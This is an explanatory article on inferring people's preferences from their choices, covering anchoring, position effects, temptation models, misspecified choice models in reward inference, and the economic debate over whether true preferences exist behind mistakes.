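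In both of Spicer and colleagues' experiments, answers to the same question agreed less often when more rounds separated them, which suggests some drift. People also became more consistent as they gained experience. Dohmen and Gerasimou found a similar practice effect among their participants, who received no feedback on their choices. The table compares the first and last of the five rounds, which presented the menus in the same order.

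| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit a strict ranking of the lotteries | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Choices violate transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Average response time | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that researchers could be justified in focusing on later choices. Practice may help people work out what they want. But Spicer and colleagues found that as people became more consistent, they did not become more likely to pick the gamble with the higher expected value. In the first experiment, participants became less likely to do so and moved towards gambles with a lower chance of the worst prize. Some participants may have adopted a simple rule to save effort.

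The two studies also seem to disagree about expected utility, possibly because they tested it differently. Spicer and colleagues found no reliable increase in fit when they used one utility function for each person's choices from the whole experiment, while Dohmen and Gerasimou checked each round separately. A person who gradually adopts a new rule could become more consistent within each round without moving closer to the function that fits all the rounds. A learner that uses only late choices will therefore get cleaner data, but possibly about a habit the person formed during the experiment.

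### Anchors and positions

Comparing repeated choices can't detect an influence that pushes every answer in the same direction. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec demonstrated such an influence in 2003. They asked business students whether they would buy products such as wine and chocolates at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers gave prices 57% to 107% higher than those with below-median numbers.

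Psychologists call this anchoring. The students' prices were still sensible relative to one another, and more than 95% of the students valued the better of two wines more highly. A learner that checked only for contradictions would have found few, even though an arbitrary number had shifted the whole scale. The size of the effect is disputed, and Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, for example, found only weak anchoring in similar experiments in 2012.

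These results are compatible with those of Spicer and colleagues, whose participants chose between gambles with stated prizes, whereas the business students had to price goods they may never have priced before. Spicer and colleagues note that many earlier experiments on estimating and identifying quantities found carry-over from one trial to the next. Choices between options shown side by side seem less vulnerable to carry-over, because each option gives the person something to compare the other with.

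The position of an option on the page can also matter. In 1998 Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick reported that candidates in Ohio elections received about 2.5 percentage points more of the vote, on average, when their names came first on the ballot. A learner can represent this as a bonus b for the option at the top. Under the logit rule with a precision of 1, the chance of picking A becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B) + bx)))

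where x is 1 if A is at the top and −1 if it is at the bottom. Suppose the true gap is 1.39 and b is 0.4. If A is always at the top, the learner that ignores position estimates a gap of 1.79. If A is at the top half the time, the estimate is about 1.34, which is close to the truth. Including b in the model removes the remaining error.

### Collecting choices with order in mind

Randomising the order of questions keeps changes over time from looking like preferences between options. Suppose the learner asks the tenant all ten questions about A and B, then all ten about B and C, then all ten about A and C. A tenant who starts with the ranking A, B, C but comes to prefer C by the end could produce the cycle in data set 2. If the learner mixes the three kinds of question, the change of mind shows up as a difference between the early and late answers to the same question.

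Randomising the order of questions can't remove an anchor from one person's data, because each person has only one first question. It helps with averages across a group, where high and low anchors tend to cancel out. For an individual, it can help to elicit choices instead of prices, or to repeat the questions on another day with a different starting point. Repeating the first few questions is even more important in an adaptive questionnaire, where the order can't be fully randomised and an early error also affects which questions follow.

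Repeating early questions at several later times also helps distinguish the effects of practice from drifting preferences. If practice makes answers more consistent, two late answers to the same question should agree more often than two early answers separated by the same interval. If preferences are drifting, agreement should fall as the interval grows. Spicer and colleagues found both patterns in the same people, so a learner that accounts for only one may misestimate the other.

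To use this information, the learner has to record when the person gave each answer. It can then let the utilities and the precision change over time:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(t) × (u(A, t) − u(B, t))))

If practice makes the tenant more precise, every utility gap, measured in units of noise, is multiplied by the same number. If the tenant instead starts to care less about rent, some gaps grow while others shrink or reverse. The learner can therefore distinguish practice from most changes in preference by looking at several pairs of options. The exception is a change that strengthens every preference in the same proportion, because the learner can't separate precision from the scale of utility using choices alone.

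## Telling preferences from systematic mistakes

Random errors average out as choices accumulate, but a systematic mistake pushes every choice in the same direction. Suppose a tenant would be better off in flat A than in flat B, with a utility gap of 1 and a precision of 1. Flat B's listing has wide-angle photos that make its rooms look bigger, which adds 2 to the utility the tenant expects from it. The tenant therefore chooses as if B were better by 1 and picks it 73% of the time. A learner that uses the logit rule will estimate a gap of about −1, and more data will shrink the standard error from 0.23 after 100 choices to 0.02 after 10,000 without correcting the estimate.

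As with anchoring, the choices can still be consistent with one another, so tests for contradictions don't detect the problem. The learner could correct its estimate if it knew how much the photos mattered, but it can infer only the sum of the preference and the bias from the choices. A gap of 1 with a bias of −2 produces the same choices as a gap of −1 with no bias.

### Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

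Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, behaviour depends on what a person wants and how the person pursues it. A reward function R represents the wants. A planner p, which includes all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots, turns any reward function into an action for every situation, so the person's behaviour is p(R). To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation but still has to work out p and R.

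They then argue that many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Let U be a function that gives flat A a utility of 1 and flat B a utility of 0.

| What the tenant wants | How the tenant chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| U | Takes the option with the highest utility | A |
| −U | Takes the option with the lowest utility | A |
| Nothing (every utility is zero) | Takes A whatever the utilities are | A |
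| Any other function | Takes A whatever the utilities are | A |

A maximiser of U and a minimiser of −U behave identically in every situation, but a program that tries to help has to know which one it is dealing with. If it takes the tenant for a minimiser of −U, it concludes that B is the better flat and steers the tenant towards it. The last row of the table works for any reward function, so behaviour never rules one out. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the program does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily reduce this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguities that remain with an error-free chooser.

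The last step of the argument concerns simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, a few extra instructions can compute the behaviour and build a degenerate pair from it, such as an agent that wants nothing and simply behaves that way. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Turning a maximiser of U into a minimiser of −U takes only two minus signs, so those two pairs are also about equally simple.

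The proof covers any programming language in which the extra instructions are short. A language designed to describe human psychology briefly could give a different answer, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why anchoring is stronger for chocolates than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so the accepted pair must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. These reasons are plausible but don't prove the conjecture. Even if it is false, simplicity still can't be used to distinguish U from −U.

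### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to tell preferences from mistakes.

It is easy to accept the assumption that people are more likely to pick an option the more they like it, and this rules out the tenant being a minimiser. To tell whether the tenant prefers B or was misled by the photos, the learner needs a more specific assumption, such as that the photos in a listing make no difference to life in the flat.

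Other evidence, such as complaints, can help too. A tenant who moves into B and complains about the small rooms gives the learner a reason to attribute the choice to the photos. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, though, a complaint is just more behaviour, and some planner would make a tenant who loves small rooms complain about them. The complaint is informative only if the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say about their preferences. That assumption is reasonable in most cases, although people's reports about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

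A learner can also study the planner separately by giving people a known goal. Ghosal and colleagues used calibration questions to measure random error this way, and the same idea works for biases. If researchers pay people to pick the larger of two flats and people keep picking the smaller one when it has wide-angle photos, the photos are causing mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly learns the link between behaviour and rewards from data instead of assuming a formula for it. This approach works only if people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals as they do in the training examples.

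### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

Another approach is to write a particular mistake into the choice model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate outcomes. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full utility. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Someone who plans to wait for the $110 will therefore change their mind on day 30.

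In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. An identical branch was closer to her starting point. If she simply preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she simply preferred the café, she would have kept walking. Temptation can explain her route. Suppose k = 1, the closer branch is two steps from the start, the branch on her route is three steps away and the café is five. Let D be the utility of doughnuts and V the utility of the café.

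| Alice's position | Value of doughnuts | Value of the café | What she does | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D/3 | V/6 | Heads for the café | V > 2D |
| Doughnut shop on the route | D | V/3 | Goes in | V < 3D |

The café is therefore worth between two and three times as much to Alice as the doughnuts, even though she ate the doughnuts. The researchers call her naive because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated person would foresee it and take a detour. If V = 2.5D and the detour to the café is six steps long, the café is worth 2.5D/7, or about 0.36D, at the start, which is still more than the D/3 from the closer doughnut shop.

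A person may also take a detour because they are walking to a noodle shop on that route and don't know that it is closed. Evans and colleagues' program therefore computes a joint posterior over the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, foresight and random noise. The detour is evidence that the person likes noodles if they probably thought the shop was open, but not if they knew it was closed.

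Evans and colleagues tested the program by comparing its conclusions with people's about three walks, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting found a preference for doughnuts more likely and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so an even split is possible, but the result still suggests that people don't infer preferences just by counting choices.

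In two other experiments, people rated or wrote explanations of the walks. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the walker visit the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, participants without that background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds matched the program's top three for both Alice's walk and the detour, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

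Agreement with human judges shows that the program's assumptions about wants and weaknesses match people's, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for standards other than human judgement.

### When the other options change the choice

People's choices can also depend on which other options are on offer. Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. The travel agent then adds a third trip, to London without coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. Under the logit rule, an extra option can only reduce the shares of the others. The same is true if each person maximises a randomly drawn utility function, as long as the new option doesn't affect the draw. Psychologists call such changes context effects.

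*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theory in which context effects arise even though preferences are stable. People have only a rough impression of each option's utility. They also make simpler comparisons, such as which trip costs less, and occasionally get these wrong. They combine both kinds of information and pick the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone is choosing between Paris, London, and London with coffee. London with coffee is better than London without it in one respect and equal in all others, which is a little evidence that it is a good option. Paris is not clearly better than either London trip, so the person has no similar evidence for it.

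Calculating the choice probabilities exactly would require averaging over every possible impression and comparison. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks on simulated choices. One estimates the expected utilities a person would work out, and the other predicts the person's choice. They call the result the computationally rational choice surrogate (CRCS).

They compared CRCS with the logit rule and with the linear context logit, a variant in which the weight of each attribute depends on the average attributes of the available options. They also tested CRCS with these shifting weights. The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood on choices it was not fitted to, so lower is better.

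| Choices | Logit rule | Linear context logit | CRCS | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Compactness of voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Value of rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best model improved on the logit rule by 2% to 6%. CRCS did less well on the cars, perhaps because it had too few sets of options to train on. Its advantage was clearer when data were scarce. In a test with up to 25 questions for each of 75 people from the rental data, it predicted from the first answer onwards their other choices better than the logit variants did. Those variants either leave out context effects or must learn them from the answers, while CRCS has many of them built in.

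### What the wrong choice model costs

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups measured the harm from using the wrong choice model, mainly with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true utility function. In the example of the tenant who is misled by photos, the learner might start with even odds on whether A or B is better by 1. If the tenant picks B seven times out of ten, a learner that treats every mistake as random noise ends up with odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of B, which is worse than if it had ignored the choices and kept even odds.

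In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses or irrational in other ways, and had a learner infer their rewards from their behaviour. When the learner treated them as merely noisy, its posterior was often worse than its prior. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to plan for a large one. A learner that assumes only noise infers that the person values the two rewards nearly equally.

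An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. The learner usually did much better when it assumed the right type of bias than when it used the noise model, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. It also did better than with the noise model when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

If the learner models a bias correctly, the bias can even make behaviour more informative. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four equally likely reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing from their behaviour. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Observing them gave the learner about as much information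 as narrowing the four candidates to two. But the learner needs a precise model of the bias to benefit, and it rarely has one for real people.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the choice model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact action has almost no probability. The true choice model can therefore differ sharply from the assumed one at the recorded actions and still be almost identical to it overall. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any recorded data, some true model of this kind makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of its largest possible value.

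Such a model would have to single out the very actions that happen to be in the data, so it's unlikely to describe a real person. Under a further assumption, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice models

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The assumption is that, under both models, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with curvature at least c. This excludes models in which an action becomes less likely and then more likely again as a reward grows.

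For example, suppose the true utility gap between two flats is 1 and is known to lie between −3 and 3, and a small bias lowers the apparent gap by 0.2. The divergence is 0.0042 and c is about 0.038, so the bound on the error is 0.47. The actual error with unlimited data is 0.2, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the choice model improves.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in data from ten people playing a lunar landing game. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour. The game was an easy case because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

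A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. If the learner assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet, which contains more peanuts, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

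Not every such error does harm. If the person would make the same choice from the assumed options as from the real ones, assuming too many options helps as often as assuming too few hurts, provided that both errors are equally likely. The worst results came when the learner wrongly included the best option and also left out some options the person really had. Suppose a tenant knows of only two flats, both damp, and picks the less damp one. If the learner assumes the tenant chose it over several dry flats and leaves out the damper one, it infers that the tenant likes damp. The average loss from this combination of errors was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the learner wrongly included the best option but left nothing out. However, the higher average depends on a few extreme cases among 24, and the typical loss was zero.

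Later work has not resolved the tension between these pessimistic and optimistic results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derived exact conditions under which the error stays below a given limit, and concluded that very mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for people whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their true one. The learner copies the person's mistake instead of correcting it, but the reward it infers works about as well in a new environment as the person's own slightly mistaken one, apart from the usual estimation error.

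*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose early behaviour is misleading about their preferences because they are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that an observer can recover those preferences under some assumptions about how people improve, but that no method can guarantee this under others.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

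A learner can predict choices well and still infer the wrong utility function. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing they could quit. A model might predict every cigarette but represent smoking as what they want. In the extreme case, a maximiser of U and a minimiser of −U make the same choices, so predictive accuracy cannot distinguish them.

In the voting-district data, the linear context logit predicted people's choices between pairs of districts better than CRCS did. De Peuter and colleagues then compared the inferred utilities with separate data, in which small groups of participants had ranked six larger sets of districts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, CRCS scored 0.62, the linear context logit 0.29 and the plain logit rule 0.16. The linear context logit may have explained choices through shifting weights that had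 little to do with what people thought of the districts.

Some of CRCS's advantage in this comparison may come from De Peuter and colleagues' own knowledge of how people choose. They refitted the models for this test with penalties on extreme settings, and they included that knowledge in the penalty for CRCS.

Predictions are more informative when the researcher changes something that should affect the mistake but not the preference. In the photo example, a learner that ignores the bias and one that models it correctly both predict that the tenant will pick B 73% of the time. If the website replaces the photos with accurate floor plans, the learner that ignores the bias still predicts 73% for B, but the one that models it predicts 73% for A. This test works only if the floor plans correct the tenant's beliefs without changing what the tenant wants.

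### Asking people to reconsider

Researchers can also let people judge whether their own choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow each of six standard rules, including transitivity and independence. If a participant accepted a rule, it determined a choice for them, possibly for real money. Someone who accepted transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C.

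Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time but often broke them when choosing between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants the conflicts and let them change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. In 47% of cases, participants changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. In just over a third, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

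Participants may have accepted the rules because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A". Participants accepted these only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. Critics replied that absurd alternatives make the standard rules look better. The experiment also gave participants no reason to reject a rule, and only those who had accepted a rule and then broken it could revise their answers.

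In an online version of the experiment, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. They may have had more mistakes to correct, or they may have been more willing to go along with a rule they were shown.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to address these criticisms. They left out the reversed rules, called the rules "choice assistants", and let every participant revise every choice. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a random draw determines which column applies:

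| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance. Lottery 1 is therefore better by the rule of stochastic dominance, because its chance of paying at least any given amount is never lower than lottery 2's and is sometimes higher. But someone who picks lottery 1 could get nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30, and regret the choice. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of people chose the worse lottery.

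Herweg and colleagues counted a rule violation as a mistake if the participant later corrected it and accepted the rule, and as intentional if the participant kept the choices and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify almost half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one rule on purpose. Intentional violations were more common than mistakes for every rule except stochastic dominance.

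The two experiments conflict less than their headline figures seem to, because neither figure is a general rate of mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions among people who had already accepted the rule, whose violations are more likely to be mistakes. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries for which regret is a sensible reason to break the rules, and about half of their participants didn't fit any category.

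A learner can interpret a violation differently depending on which rule it breaks. If someone picks a stochastically dominated lottery, the learner can reasonably start by guessing that the choice was a mistake. If someone violates independence or a similar rule, the learner should consider that expected utility may be the wrong model of their preferences. The learner can also ask people to reconsider and give more weight to their revised choices. That weighting assumes that people's second thoughts are closer to their preferences than their first, which is another normative assumption.

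### The dispute over true preferences

Most of these methods assume that there is a stable utility function behind a person's mistakes. Economists disagree about whether this is true.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argue that some choices are clearly mistakes. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before they cross the road and get hit by a car from the right. The visitors wanted to cross safely, but habit made them look the wrong way. Economists can therefore exclude choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation, and infer preferences from the rest.

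For the remaining choices, Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 that one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, however the options are presented. If changing the presentation reverses the choice, and there are no grounds for excluding either version, their rule doesn't rank the two options. This approach therefore doesn't need a complete utility function.

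In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the search for true preferences. They argued that economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining the psychology of how the inner agent forms its preferences. Suppose a cafeteria customer picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still feel more like eating cake when it is at the front, without getting any fact wrong or making any error in reasoning. Removing the customer's mistakes would then not reveal a single ranking of cake and fruit. Their argument is close to the view that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

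Each argument is most convincing for its own kind of case. The visitors have a false belief about where traffic is coming from, while the cafeteria customer may have no false beliefs. The tenant misled by wide-angle photos resembles the visitors, because the photos create a false belief about the size of the rooms. If the tenant is simply drawn to whichever flat is at the top of the page, the case is closer to the cafeteria.

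Alice's choice to buy doughnuts is harder to classify. She may have been wrong about what she would do when she reached the shop, but she knew what she was choosing when she went in. To call that choice a mistake, a learner has to give her earlier plan more weight than her desire at the door. Evans and colleagues do this by treating her undiscounted utilities as her preferences. Someone who thinks the desire at the door counts just as much could accept their account of her behaviour and still deny that she made a mistake.
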